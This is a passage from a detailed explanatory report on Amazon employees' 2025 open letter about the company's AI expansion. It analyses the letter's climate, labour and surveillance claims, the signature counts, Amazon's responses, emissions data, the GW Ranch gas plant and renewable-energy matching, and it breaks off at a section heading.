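# The Amazon employees' open letter on AI: its claims, its demands and what followed

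## What the letter says and who signed it

On 26 November 2025, a group of Amazon workers published an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 employees, that asked the company's leadership to roll out artificial intelligence more responsibly. The signatories warned that Amazon's "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach" to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, to our jobs, and to the earth". The date comes from the OECD's *Amazon Employees Warn of AI Expansion Risks to Jobs, Climate, and Democracy* (2025), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards.

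Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ), which organised the letter, is a group of Amazon corporate workers that is independent of the company and has campaigned on climate issues since 2018. In *Who We Are*, the group takes credit for pushing Amazon into the Climate Pledge, the company's 2019 commitment to reach net-zero carbon emissions across its operations by 2040.

AECJ addressed the letter to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and the "S-team", his group of senior executives. The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon employees say they were interrogated over data center comments* puts the S-team at roughly two dozen people. The signers open with slogans they hear at work, such as "sink or swim" and "work with it or be replaced". They base their right to speak on the fact that they develop, train and use AI, and so feel responsible for what it does. They then make three accusations and three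 demands.

### The accusations

The signers first accuse Amazon of "casting aside its climate goals to build AI". Their main evidence is that the company's annual emissions have grown by roughly 35% since 2019, when it promised to reach net zero, and they say the AI race is moving it further from that goal. They cite a plan to spend $150 billion on new data centers for AI. They say many of these will be in drought-stressed regions, where they will use scarce water, or in places where their demand for electricity will make utilities keep coal plants running or build new gas plants. The signers also say that Amazon "killed legislation" that would have required its data centers to use clean energy, and that Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, helps oil companies drill for more oil and gas.

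The signers give no period for the $150 billion. In the Fortune article *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*, Paoli (2025) traces a figure almost as large to a March 2024 Bloomberg report, which spread the money over 15 years. By the time the letter appeared, the signers' figure was badly out of date as a measure of the build-out and, if anything, understated the spending. Amazon (2025) reported in its third-quarter results that it had spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the preceding twelve months, up 78% in a year, though that total covers more than data centers.

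Work is the subject of the second accusation. Staff must use AI now, the signers write, while Amazon invests in a future in which it is "easier to discard us". They start from Jassy's own forecast that the company will soon be full of AI tools and "agents" (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and that he expects to employ fewer people. Jassy has also promised that the remaining jobs will be "even more exciting and fun". Against this the signers set what they say they experience:

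- higher expected output and shorter timelines
- orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes
- heavy investment in AI, with little in their own careers

The signatories say that workers in the warehouses and delivery network face worse conditions, with faster work, surveillance, injuries and burnout. They also say that Amazon is trying to have the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) declared unconstitutional. The NLRB is the US agency that enforces private-sector workers' right to organise.

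The third accusation is the longest and the loosest. The signers say Amazon is helping to build "a more militarized surveillance state with fewer protections for ordinary people". Much of their case pairs something the Trump administration wants with something Amazon has done. The military wants AI quickly, and Amazon has announced a collaboration with a company that makes software for autonomous weapons. The director of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants its deportations to run "like Prime, but with human beings", and Amazon provides cloud services to ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, and to Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies ICE. President Trump demanded an end to "wokeness" in AI, and Amazon scaled back its diversity commitments and offered the administration a discount on AWS worth $1 billion.

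Under the same heading, the signers also say that Amazon lobbied alongside Meta, Microsoft and Google for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. They say that it is rebuilding its Ring doorbell cameras around AI and bringing back a tool that lets police request footage, and that it uses AI to watch warehouse workers and customers. They also object to Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's control of The Washington Post, which he owns. They fear that power will pass to an increasingly authoritarian government and a handful of companies.

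These claims need different kinds of proof. A reader can check the 35% against Amazon's published emissions. "Casting aside" is a judgement about priorities, and a company can miss its interim goals for years while still intending to meet them. The pairings in the third accusation are weaker because they suggest a common purpose without showing one. Amazon may have cut back its diversity commitments for reasons unconnected with AI, and a cloud contract with a government department does not show which of the department's tasks use the service.

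### The demands

Each accusation has a matching demand, though the demands differ a good deal in precision.

Under the heading "No AI with dirty energy", the signers want a public plan with three parts:

1. Amazon would power all its data centers with "100% additional, local renewable energy, 24/7". "Additional" means generation that would not exist without the buyer, and "24/7" means supply in every hour of the day.
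2. It would stop providing oil and gas companies with custom AI that helps them drill more oil faster.
3. It would publish a detailed, science-backed path showing how it will meet its climate commitments.

The second demand, "No AI without employee voices", is for "ethical AI working groups" of non-managers across the company. These would have "significant ownership" over four things:

- the goals of each organisation within Amazon
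- how AI is used there, or whether it is used at all
- how AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes happen, or whether they happen at all
- how to limit side effects such as environmental damage

In the third demand, "No AI for violence, surveillance, or mass deportation", the signers say Amazon should not help surveil civilians in Gaza, collaborate with AI companies that specialise in drone warfare, or support what they call a "mass deportation machine".

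An outsider with the right electricity data could test whether Amazon had met the main point of the energy demand. The demand for working groups is harder to test, since "significant ownership" might mean a veto, a vote or a right to comment. The last demand gives examples but no general rule, so it is unclear whether ordinary cloud storage for the Department of Homeland Security would violate it. The signers also complain about water, lobbying against state AI laws, the case against the NLRB and warehouse injuries, but they ask for nothing specific on any of these.

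Some of the missing remedies were in an earlier draft. AECJ had put it online by late September 2025, under the title *Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*, and was already inviting people outside Amazon to support it. The draft demanded that Amazon end its attacks on the NLRB and on workers who try to unionise, and that it stop relying on low-quality carbon offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere. It was also bolder and more specific than the final letter on employee voice. It called for leadership to hold a live all-hands meeting about AI with unscreened questions, and for every organisation to then have a council of non-managers "chosen by their peers", including logistics workers. The councils' remit would have covered whether Amazon makes AI use compulsory and whether it uses AI to surveil workers.

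The most important change from the draft is the loss of peer selection. The final text doesn't specify who would pick the members of a working group, and a group that management appoints is very different from a council that co-workers elect. In other respects the final version goes further than the draft. It gives the groups a say over organisational goals in general and adds the complaints about water, Ring and autonomous weapons.

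The signers complain of pressure to use AI in their daily work, and they want the working groups to decide on its use. A group could presumably vote to keep a tool or even to require it. Press summaries have blurred this demand. HR Grapevine's *'Staggering damage'*, which partly relays reporting by the magazine WIRED, lists an end to the pressure itself among the demands.

### How signing worked

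AECJ members told reporters that they began gathering signatures in October 2025, according to HR Grapevine. The pace picked up after Amazon announced late that month that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs.

AECJ used signers' contact details to verify that they worked at Amazon, and it promised never to share those details with the company or anyone else. It published no names and withheld job titles and teams until at least 1,000 people had signed, which kept early signers off a short, easily searched list.

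Staff had reason to be careful because Amazon requires employees to get approval before speaking publicly, including on social media, about its business, products, services, technology or customers (Fortune, 2020). They may describe their own experience of work if they make clear that they do not speak for the company, but a letter about emissions, lobbying and defence work goes well beyond that. In the questions and answers beneath the letter, AECJ tells hesitant colleagues, "We understand why you're scared because we are too," and leaves the decision to them.

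Software engineers are by far the largest group on the published list of signers' job titles, and many of them work for AWS. Some signers come from the teams that the accusations concern most directly, including sustainability, Ring, artificial general intelligence and Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. A few directors signed, as did a good number of principal engineers, who are among the most senior technical staff. The list also includes warehouse pickers, packers, recruiters, data center technicians and a Whole Foods cashier. Signers chose how much to reveal, so some gave a rank and a team while others gave only "Associate" or "Employee".

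Some of the signers are not strictly Amazon employees. Several drivers name the contracted delivery company they work for, and others drive for Flex, Amazon's scheme for independent drivers. AECJ evidently counted people who work for Amazon in practice, even if Amazon does not employ them directly.

People outside the company signed a separate and much vaguer statement, which does not mention the individual demands. In AECJ's *Let's Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*, they declare support for the employees and call Amazon's "irresponsible" development and rollout of AI concerning for anyone who values nature, democracy and workers' rights. Many of these supporters worked for Google, Microsoft, Meta or Apple, but AECJ's summary of the list also includes students, teachers, nurses, librarians and baristas. Kanchwala (2025), in *'Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth'*,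 incompletely described them as coming from Amazon's rivals.

### What the numbers can bear

The page for outside supporters had 2,436 signatures on 27 November 2025, the day after publication. *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the total had passed 3,600 by 2 December. Employees joined more slowly, and Kanchwala gave their number as 1,039 on 1 December.

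The outside count had reached 4,034 by 4 March 2026 and was unchanged in November, when AECJ's letter page listed 1,235 employees, the same number as in April. Both totals carry the words "and counting", and on its *Campaigns* page (2026), updated on 2 November, AECJ was still asking colleagues to sign. Either very few people signed after the first months or AECJ stopped adding them. A backlog is possible, because AECJ had said that it would update the list periodically after verification. The public count shows a burst of support around the launch and the layoffs, but not whether opinion inside Amazon shifted during 2026.

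The 1,235 signers equal about 0.08% of Amazon's workforce, which the company reported as 1,578,000 full-time and part-time employees for the third quarter of 2025. Some coverage, including Paoli's, used 1.53 million, which matches Amazon's figure for the second quarter of 2024, but the difference hardly affects the share. The 0.08% figure is a slight overstatement because AECJ's list includes some contracted drivers, while Amazon's headcount excludes contractors and temporary staff.

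Most of Amazon's employees work in warehouses and were less likely to hear about a letter from a corporate workers' group. Paoli puts the company's corporate staff at about 350,000. Some signers were plainly not corporate employees, so at most about 0.35% of corporate staff signed the letter.

AECJ's 2019 climate letter gathered over 8,700 worker signatures, about seven times as many as this one. Fewer workers may have signed this time because they were afraid after the layoffs, because signing meant endorsing a view of the Trump administration as well as a view of data centers, or because fewer agreed with the cause. The signature counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

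Low turnout is poor evidence that the other 99.9% disagree. An employee might not have seen the letter, might have worried about being identified, or might have accepted the climate accusation but not the one about surveillance. The signatures also cannot establish that the signers speak for a silent majority, because the non-signers' views are unknown and the signers volunteered after an appeal from a campaigning group rather than being chosen as a sample. Each signature covers the whole letter, so the total does not show how many people signed mainly because of jobs, Gaza or gas plants.

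Because the signatories are anonymous, outsiders cannot contact them or look for duplicates and must rely on AECJ's checks. The published job titles make large-scale fabrication unlikely, since Amazon could easily have exposed it, but they don't show that any particular entry is genuine.

The signatures show only that more than a thousand people, many of them in a position to see how Amazon builds and uses AI, were worried enough to give their details to a group that the company's management had little reason to like. That makes their accounts worth considering on matters inside the company, such as shorter deadlines or pointless AI projects. A signer's job title adds little to claims about Amazon's emissions or lobbying, which have to be checked against the public record.

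### Why they signed

AECJ's organisers explained their timing by describing "a deep pit in our stomachs" at working for a company whose leaders, in their view, actively support the Trump administration and exploit workers and the planet. They believed they had only a short time to demand something else.

Individual signers gave more specific reasons. HR Grapevine reports that a senior engineering manager with over two decades at Amazon signed because the manager believed a manufactured "race" in AI had "empowered executives to trample workers and the environment". Some engineers said managers expected them to double their productivity with AI tools, and one employee called the tools' output "slop". Another employee recalled a company-wide briefing that forecast a tenfold rise in data center demand by 2027 and promoted a 9% cut in water use, which the employee dismissed as "a drop in the bucket".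 Reporters or organisers selected these few accounts, which may not be typical of the signers.

Neither the letter nor the quoted signers call for an end to AI. The signers say they want its "promised gains" to give everyone more freedom to rest, create and spend time with family. The three demands set conditions on AI's energy, governance and customers, and Amazon could meet them all and still build models. But the energy condition would probably slow construction, and Amazon would lose contracts under the ban on military and deportation work.

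The letter also does not mention superintelligence, systems escaping human control or human extinction, the dangers that dominate much writing about AI safety. The signers object to a race for "the most powerful AI" because of its current effects on emissions, working conditions and political power. AECJ said it wrote the letter because everyone was talking about AI and hardly anyone was raising these points. It hoped that a well-publicised letter would change the conversation, press Amazon's leadership to respond in some way and show other tech workers that they had a stake in how AI develops.

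AECJ's campaign material also questioned whether AI worked. Its questions and answers cited an MIT study reporting that 95% of corporate AI purchases had failed to raise profits, and suggested that an AI bubble might burst. This fits poorly with the second accusation, since a tool that does not work is a poor replacement for staff, although managers can still cut jobs because they expect it to work. By November 2026 the group had a stronger argument. In *Campaigns* it recalls that it took up AI about two years earlier, unsure whether it was "all hype", and soon concluded that the rollout carried large social risks even if AI became more useful. On that view, the case about jobs becomes more pressing as AI improves.

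### Amazon's first replies

Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser responded in the first round of coverage that the company remained committed to net-zero emissions by 2040. He added that progress "will not always be linear", which HR Grapevine noted was a repeat of earlier company comments.

Glasser's statement to Fortune, which Paoli reported on 2 December, was sharper. He said the claim that Amazon had abandoned its climate commitments was "categorically false" and "ignores the facts". He pointed to two agreements on advanced nuclear energy, more than 600 renewable energy projects worldwide and work to make Amazon's operations, including data centers, more efficient. Asked about AI-related job cuts, he referred Fortune to a memo by Beth Galetti, Amazon's senior vice president of people and experience. Galetti had written that the current generation of AI was the most transformative technology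 since the internet and was letting companies innovate much faster.

The climate reply answers only part of the accusation. Glasser denied that Amazon had given up its goal, but he did not dispute in either statement that emissions had risen by about 35%, and both can be true. A worldwide count of renewable projects also does not address a demand for local power at every hour. Galetti's memo came out with the October layoffs, before the letter existed. It explains why Amazon wanted to reorganise and does not address the proposal for working groups.

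In the published replies, Glasser did not address the oil and gas work, the clean-energy legislation, the pressure to produce more, the NLRB case or any part of the third accusation, from Ring to deportation. Reporters may not have asked him about some of these points, or may have left out his answers.

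## Whether Amazon's climate goals have given way to AI

The letter's main climate figure, a rise in Amazon's emissions of "roughly 35%" since 2019, is now out of date. In its sustainability report of July 2026, Amazon put its 2025 emissions at 80.85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that adds up greenhouse gases by their warming effect. That is 58% more than the 51.17 million tonnes it emitted in 2019, the year of the Climate Pledge.

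### The emissions record

When the signers wrote, the latest emissions figures were for 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Emissions Climbed 6% in 2024 on Data Center Buildout* (2025), Amazon first reported 68.25 million tonnes for that year. That is 33% above 2019. Amazon later restated the figure as 69.55 million, or 36% above 2019. The letter's "roughly 35%" was fair on either basis.

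The restatement also explains why press reports disagree about 2025. Amazon reports a 16% rise, which compares 80.85 million with the restated figure for the previous year. *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) gives 18%, which matches a comparison with the original 68.25 million. The 16% figure is better because Amazon has calculated every year from 2022 onwards with the same updated method, while the 18% figure mixes two methods.

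The 58% rise also compares figures calculated with different methods, since only those from 2022 onwards use the updated method. The update raised the 2024 figure by about 2%. If it raised the 2019 figure by the same proportion, the rise since then would be about 55%, which makes no real difference to the argument.

The signers accused Amazon of casting aside its goals "to build AI", but much of the 35% growth in emissions they cited came before the AI boom. Amazon's emissions rose to 71.54 million tonnes in 2021, as its business expanded rapidly during the pandemic, and then fell to 65.28 million in 2023. On the restated figures, about three-quarters of the increase between 2019 and 2024 had already happened by 2023. Some of that early growth came from cloud computing, but the 35% figure was weak evidence about AI in particular.

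The 2025 figures are much better evidence. Emissions rose by 11.3 million tonnes that year, more than in either pandemic year and the largest annual increase since Amazon made the pledge.

### Where the growth came from

Amazon breaks its emissions down by category. The figures here are in millions of tonnes of CO2e, with some of the smaller categories combined.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
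|---|---|---|---|
| Capital goods (buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) | 11.82 | 16.96 | +5.14 |
| Other purchased goods and services | 16.71 | 18.63 | +1.92 |
| Transport by other companies | 13.34 | 14.88 | +1.54 |
| Producing and supplying the fuel and energy Amazon uses | 4.55 | 5.70 | +1.15 |
| Purchased electricity | 2.80 | 3.74 | +0.94 |
| Direct operations, mainly Amazon's own delivery network | 15.13 | 15.37 | +0.24 |
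| Business travel, commuting and customers' use of Amazon devices | 5.20 | 5.57 | +0.37 |
| Total | 69.55 | 80.85 | +11.30 |

Capital goods account for 45% of the rise. Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, said data center construction materials in particular had become a big problem (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*).

Emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34% but added less than a million tonnes. The reported emissions are small because Amazon credits its renewable energy purchases against the power it uses before calculating emissions, so they don't show how much power plants emitted to supply the data centers. Amazon declined to tell McDonnell the exact mix of sources for its data centers' electricity.

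Deliveries contributed relatively little to the increase in emissions, even though Amazon shipped more packages that year than ever before. Amazon's direct operations and other companies' transport together added 1.8 million tonnes, about 16% of the increase.

Trellis' *Amazon stays 'stubborn' on net-zero pledge* points out that Amazon does not publish separate emissions for AWS, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much of the growth comes from data centers. Data centers probably account for the most emissions in capital goods, purchased electricity and the supply of energy, which together grew by 7.2 million tonnes, or 64% of the total rise. But those three categories also include warehouses and the charging of electric vans, and some data center emissions must fall in other categories. Around half of the 2025 increase seems a reasonable guess for data centers' share, though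 the true share could be well above or below that.

Hurst told McDonnell that Amazon's carbon footprint was rising because of the data center build-out and would keep rising for years. Amazon and the signers now agree on that part of the accusation.

### How much Amazon is spending

The signers' figure of $150 billion for data centers over 15 years averages $10 billion a year. Amazon's total capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) was $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In February Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, and in July it raised that figure to $220 billion.

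Amazon's spending totals are not directly comparable with the signers' number because they also cover robots, semiconductors and satellites. Jassy has said most of the 2026 money is for AI data centers. Amazon spent $77.26 billion in the third quarter, about half the signers' 15-year sum, and Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

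This spending suggests another large rise in emissions for 2026. If emissions from capital goods grew in line with capital expenditure, they would increase by about 72%, or 12 million tonnes, which is more than the rise in Amazon's total emissions in 2025. That estimate is probably too high, since producing expensive chips emits much less carbon per dollar than producing concrete or steel. But emissions from capital goods grew by 43% in 2025, and Amazon has since sped up construction.

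### The gas plant at GW Ranch

The signers warned that demand from data centers would make utilities build new gas plants. In August 2026 Amazon confirmed that it would power a data center campus with a private gas plant.

Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, broke the story in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*. It had used satellite images to connect three Amazon construction permits to GW Ranch, a site of more than 8,000 acres in Pecos County, West Texas. Amazon has acquired the site and plans to buy the gas plant's electricity. The campus there will be Amazon's first off the grid, at least initially.

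Pacifico Energy, the developer, had already obtained a state air permit for 7.65 gigawatts of gas-fired generation from 35 turbines. It expects to supply the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027 and says supply could eventually exceed 5 gigawatts.

The permit allows the plant to emit about 33.2 million tons of CO2e a year, according to the *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* on the website of TCEQ, the Texas environmental regulator. American air permits use short tons of 2,000 pounds, so this is about 30.1 million metric tonnes, consistent with the "more than 30 million metric tonnes" in CTV News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres*. Emissions at that limit would equal 37% of Amazon's reported 2025 footprint, which is also measured in metric tonnes.

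The plant is unlikely to emit that much. If all 35 turbines ran at full power all year, the limit would equal about 0.45 tonnes of CO2e per megawatt-hour. That is a normal rate for gas generation, so the limit seems to assume constant operation at full power. But an off-grid plant needs spare turbines, because the campus has no other supply when one fails or needs maintenance. Cleanview later clarified that the permit gives a nominal delivered output of 5 gigawatts.

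Scaling the ceiling down in proportion gives a rough idea of each stage:

| Output | Emissions a year (million tonnes) | Share of Amazon's 2025 footprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt, the first phase | about 4 | 5% |
| 5 gigawatts, the nominal output | about 20 | 24% |
| 7.65 gigawatts, the permit's ceiling | about 30 | 37% |

Even the first phase could emit slightly more than the 3.74 million tonnes that Amazon reported for all its purchased electricity worldwide in 2025.

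The later phases may never be built. Gabriel Collins, a researcher at Rice University's Baker Institute, told The Texas Tribune that such projects come online gradually, perhaps 100 megawatts at a time over several years, and might not reach full capacity. He added that even a small fraction of what the permit describes would be "a tremendous facility".

Pacifico's plans also include 750 megawatts of solar panels and 1.8 gigawatts of batteries. Amazon says only that it is exploring solar and storage at the site. Even if built, the panels would average perhaps 200 megawatts over a year, only about 4% of a 5-gigawatt load.

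The permit may also understate the climate damage because it covers only the site, and the gas supply chain leaks methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, before the fuel gets there. CTV News adds that private plants of this kind generally use less efficient equipment than utilities do.

Several reports said GW Ranch could become the largest single source of greenhouse gases in the United States. That is true if it reaches its maximum of 5 gigawatts, at which it would emit about 22 million short tons. The usual comparison is with the James H. Miller Jr. coal plant in Alabama, which emitted more than 20 million tons in 2024 according to Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, but roughly 16 million according to TechRadar's *Amazon's new Texas AI data center could become the biggest CO2 polluter*. GW Ranch would easily exceed the lower figure but only narrowly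 exceed the higher one.

*Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, a Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon campaign page connected with the environmental group Stand.earth, dates the expansion towards 5 gigawatts to 2031. The campaigners argue that most of the pollution would come from phases that Amazon has not yet built and could still cancel. They are right that the later phases would account for most of it, since the first phase is only 13% of the permitted capacity.

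Amazon defends the project mostly on cost. Spokesperson Margaret Callahan told Webb that Amazon would pay the full cost of its power without raising household bills, and that it had designed the campus to join the grid when a connection became available. Amazon also points to its 40 carbon-free energy projects in Texas, totalling almost 10 gigawatts of capacity.

Luke Metzger, who runs the campaign group Environment Texas, told Webb that electricity from the state's grid is much cleaner than the gas power because of the grid's growing wind, solar and battery capacity. By his account, Amazon is accepting higher emissions to get power sooner. Amazon's statement supports the point about speed, since the company says it will move to the grid once it can get a connection.

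The plant may also be hard to identify in Amazon's reporting. According to San Antonio Current's *Amazon's new Texas data center campus could become nation's largest polluter*, Amazon would buy the electricity but not operate the turbines, and it is unclear whether the company will treat the plant as an unrelated entity.

GW Ranch is the largest part of a wider turn to gas. Cleanview counts 17.5 gigawatts of new gas generation that utilities and independent companies are building to serve Amazon, in *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers*. One of the plants, a 4.5-gigawatt project at Homer City, Pennsylvania, had no customer until Amazon filed plans for a 36-building campus there. If the eight plants ran about 85% of the time, they would generate roughly as much electricity as Amazon's entire carbon-free portfolio, which the company puts at 131,000 gigawatt-hours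 a year.

Data centers do not always need new gas plants. Amazon brought more than a gigawatt of computing online at New Carlisle, Indiana, by using spare capacity on the existing grid instead of building new power plants. Cleanview says that Amazon prefers this approach but is having more trouble finding suitable sites.

### Water

The evidence is weaker for the signers' claim that new data centers would use scarce water in drought-stressed regions, though Amazon's figures partly support it. Amazon reports that its data centers withdrew 9.4 billion litres of water in 2025. At the sites it owns or leases, 22% of withdrawals were in areas of high or extremely high water stress and 48% were in areas of low stress.

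An average Amazon data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, compared with around 170,000 for an average American one, according to company figures in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion*. Tom's Hardware cautions that Amazon does not separate ordinary cloud facilities from new AI ones, which may need much more cooling. GW Ranch is due to use brackish groundwater that Amazon says is unsuitable for drinking or irrigation.

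Amazon has also become more water-efficient, withdrawing 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2025, down from 0.25 in 2021. One employee dismissed a 9% cut as too small. That figure is probably the saving Amazon expects from a new cooling system for AI hardware, compared with its evaporative air-cooled data centers. The employee had a point, given how fast demand is growing, but Amazon had already made the larger reduction since 2021 by other means.

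Amazon aims to be "water positive" by 2030, which means returning more water to communities than its data centers use directly. It says it is 75% of the way there. The goal is a global total, so Amazon could meet it while taking more water than it returns in a dry region. The goal also leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the data centers' electricity.

### Lobbying and oil

The bill that the signers say Amazon "killed" appears to be Oregon's House Bill 2816 of 2023, which would have required large data centers to move to clean electricity by 2040. Amazon lobbied against the bill and it failed, but bills fail for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that Amazon killed it. The deadline was the same year as Amazon's own net-zero goal, so Amazon's opposition suggests that it wanted to keep the goal voluntary.

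AECJ has since made a similar complaint about carbon accounting, accusing Amazon of pressing two standards bodies, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and the Science Based Targets initiative, to adopt weaker rules (GeekWire, 2026). Amazon says it is trying to modernise the accounting rules for electricity so that they reward investment in clean power. New rules could change Amazon's reported emissions even if what power plants burn stays the same.

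AWS openly markets its services to the oil and gas industry. It is unclear how much difference its tools make, and Amazon's carbon footprint doesn't measure this. The footprint's category for the use of sold products covers Amazon devices. No line covers oil that customers find or extract with help from AWS, so even a large effect would appear only in other companies' accounts.

If Amazon met the signers' demand and stopped supplying custom AI for drilling, its own reported emissions would hardly change. The case for the demand depends on the effect on oil production, which the signers do not estimate. That effect would also be difficult to measure from outside, because an oil company that lost access to AWS could turn to another cloud provider.

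### Amazon's case

Amazon's main defence is that its emissions have grown far more slowly than its business. Revenue rose by 156% between 2019 and 2025, while carbon intensity, or emissions per dollar of revenue, fell by 38%. At its 2019 intensity, Amazon would have emitted about 131 million tonnes in 2025 instead of 81 million.

The fall in carbon intensity is a real improvement, but it somewhat overstates Amazon's progress. Inflation lowers intensity by raising revenue without any extra activity, and so does faster growth in businesses that emit less per dollar. A lower intensity also doesn't help the climate if total emissions still rise. In 2025, carbon intensity rose by 3%, its first increase since 2019, because emissions grew faster than revenue.

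Amazon has a better record in deliveries. Emissions per shipped unit are down 39% since 2019, and the company had more than 52,700 electric delivery vans in use at the end of 2025. It also cut air freight from 10% of its transoceanic shipments to 3% in a year. Rapid growth in construction makes these efforts much less impressive. Lower-carbon building materials saved 195,000 tonnes of emissions in 2025, less than 4% of the increase from capital goods.

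The company also argues that its data centers process data about four times as efficiently as customers' own. That is a good argument when a customer moves existing work to AWS, but it is much weaker for AI, where much of the computing would not otherwise have happened.

Amazon has invested heavily in clean energy. As of January 2026 it had backed 712 projects with a combined capacity of 42 gigawatts, including 80 new projects in 2025. It has an agreement with Talen Energy for 1.9 gigawatts of nuclear power until 2042. It has also agreed to invest in X-energy, a developer of small nuclear reactors, in a deal that is meant to add 5 gigawatts to the American grid by 2039.

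The Talen deal supports existing nuclear power, which may prevent a closure but adds little new supply. The new reactors are targeted for one year before Amazon's net-zero deadline, well after the first turbines at GW Ranch and Homer City, which are due in 2027.

Hurst says none of this means the goal has changed. She told McDonnell that the rise in emissions was expected and "not going to be a one-year story", but that Amazon was "absolutely gunning towards" 2040. Amazon also says in its sustainability report that when it made the pledge, it expected emissions to increase in the near term. According to Holmberg, Google's emissions also rose, by 16% in 2025, and were 82% above 2019 levels.

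The delay makes the target harder to reach. Starting in 2019, Amazon could have reached zero by 2040 by cutting its emissions by about 2.4 million tonnes each year. Starting from 2025, it would have to cut 5.4 million tonnes each year, and it expects its emissions to keep rising first. Net zero lets Amazon balance some remaining emissions with carbon removal and other projects, but it would need far more of these projects if it left the cuts until late.

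At an event in September, Hurst admitted that Amazon did not know all the ways it would reach the goal (Harder, 2026, *At New York Climate Week, Amazon defends massive natural gas plant*). Amazon therefore does not yet have the complete path to net zero that the signers asked for.

Amazon has kept the 2040 date, continues to spend heavily on clean energy and publishes figures that embarrass it, so "casting aside" is still too strong if it means that the company has dropped the goal. The accusation is fairer if it means that Amazon puts the speed of the AI build-out first whenever the two conflict, and the evidence for that is good. Hurst told the same audience that Amazon would buy clean energy "where and whenever possible", but put no such condition on the promise that "we will continue to grow our business". GW Ranch shows that when Amazon cannot get clean power fast enough, it builds anyway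 and uses gas. Defending the plant, Callahan said, "The world looks different now than when we co-founded the climate pledge."

Amazon has also made a newer commitment that outsiders can check before 2040. In October 2026 Matt Garman, the head of AWS, announced a Data Center Commitment in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose*. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon will publish its energy and water consumption every year, along with the share of its electricity that comes from carbon-free sources. The campaigners against GW Ranch object that the commitment sets no limits on gas or emissions.

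## What "100% additional, local renewable energy, 24/7" would require

Amazon reports that it matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy in 2025, for the third year running. That figure is an annual total, and it can include clean power from another time of year, from another grid, or from plants that would have run without Amazon's money. The signers' demand for "additional", "local" and "24/7" renewable energy would rule out all three.

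### Matching by the year and by the hour

Electricity from all sources mixes on a grid, so nobody can trace a wind farm's power to a particular building. Companies instead use renewable energy certificates (RECs) to claim renewable power. A generator gets one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable power it produces. A buyer can claim that megawatt-hour by "retiring" the certificate, which prevents anyone else from using it. In annual matching, a company retires one certificate for each megawatt-hour it uses over the year. In hourly matching, clean power counts only if a plant generates it in the same hour that the company uses electricity, usually on the same grid.

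A data center that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. If its owner buys the whole output of a solar farm that produces 200 megawatts for 12 hours a day and nothing for the other 12, that is also 2,400 megawatt-hours, so annual matching is 100%. But the farm produces twice what the data center needs during the day, and at night the data center runs on whatever else the grid has. The hourly score is the smaller of generation and use in each hour, added up and divided by total use. In this example, it is 1,200 divided by 2,400, or 50%.

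A battery can move some of the daytime surplus into the night. If it gives back 85% of the energy put into it, the scores are:

| Supply | Annual matching | Hourly matching |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW of solar | 100% | 50% |
| 200 MW of solar and a battery that delivers 100 MW for 4 hours | 100% | 67% |
| 200 MW of solar and a battery that delivers 100 MW for up to 12 hours | 100% | 93% |
| 218 MW of solar and the 12-hour battery | 109% | 100% |

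Annual matching stays almost the same across the rows, although the data center's dependence on other power plants falls from half its electricity to none. The last row also understates the difficulty, because real solar farms have cloudy weeks and short winter days, and no overnight battery can carry July's surplus into January. A buyer that wants to cover every hour therefore has to combine solar with wind, storage and plants that can run at any time.

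The same data center can also have two different carbon footprints. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose rules most companies use to count their emissions, requires two calculations for purchased electricity. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method uses what the company has contracted to buy. If the local grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the data center's emissions are 960 tonnes a day by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method under today's annual rules.

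### Where Amazon's 100% comes from

Amazon adds the output of its own renewable projects to the renewable power already in the grids it uses, then divides the sum by its electricity consumption. In an *Independent Accountants' Review Report* dated May 2026, the accounting firm Ernst & Young found nothing in the 2025 result that needed material correction. The firm did a limited review of whether Amazon had followed its own criteria, which are much looser than the signers' demand.

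The formula counts renewable power already in the grid's supply, which is not additional. If a fifth of a local grid's electricity is renewable, Amazon counts that fifth and needs projects only for the rest. Amazon's *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025) says the company calculates the percentage over a calendar year and "aims to" buy renewable power on the grids where it uses electricity, but may buy elsewhere. When its projects produce less than forecast, it makes up the difference with "unbundled" certificates, which are sold separately from the electricity.

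Amazon reports market-based emissions of 3.74 million tonnes from its purchased electricity in 2025. It publishes the location-based figure, 21.82 million tonnes, only in a footnote to Ernst & Young's review of its emissions. Using that figure would raise Amazon's total footprint from about 81 million tonnes to 99 million.

### How AECJ got 22%

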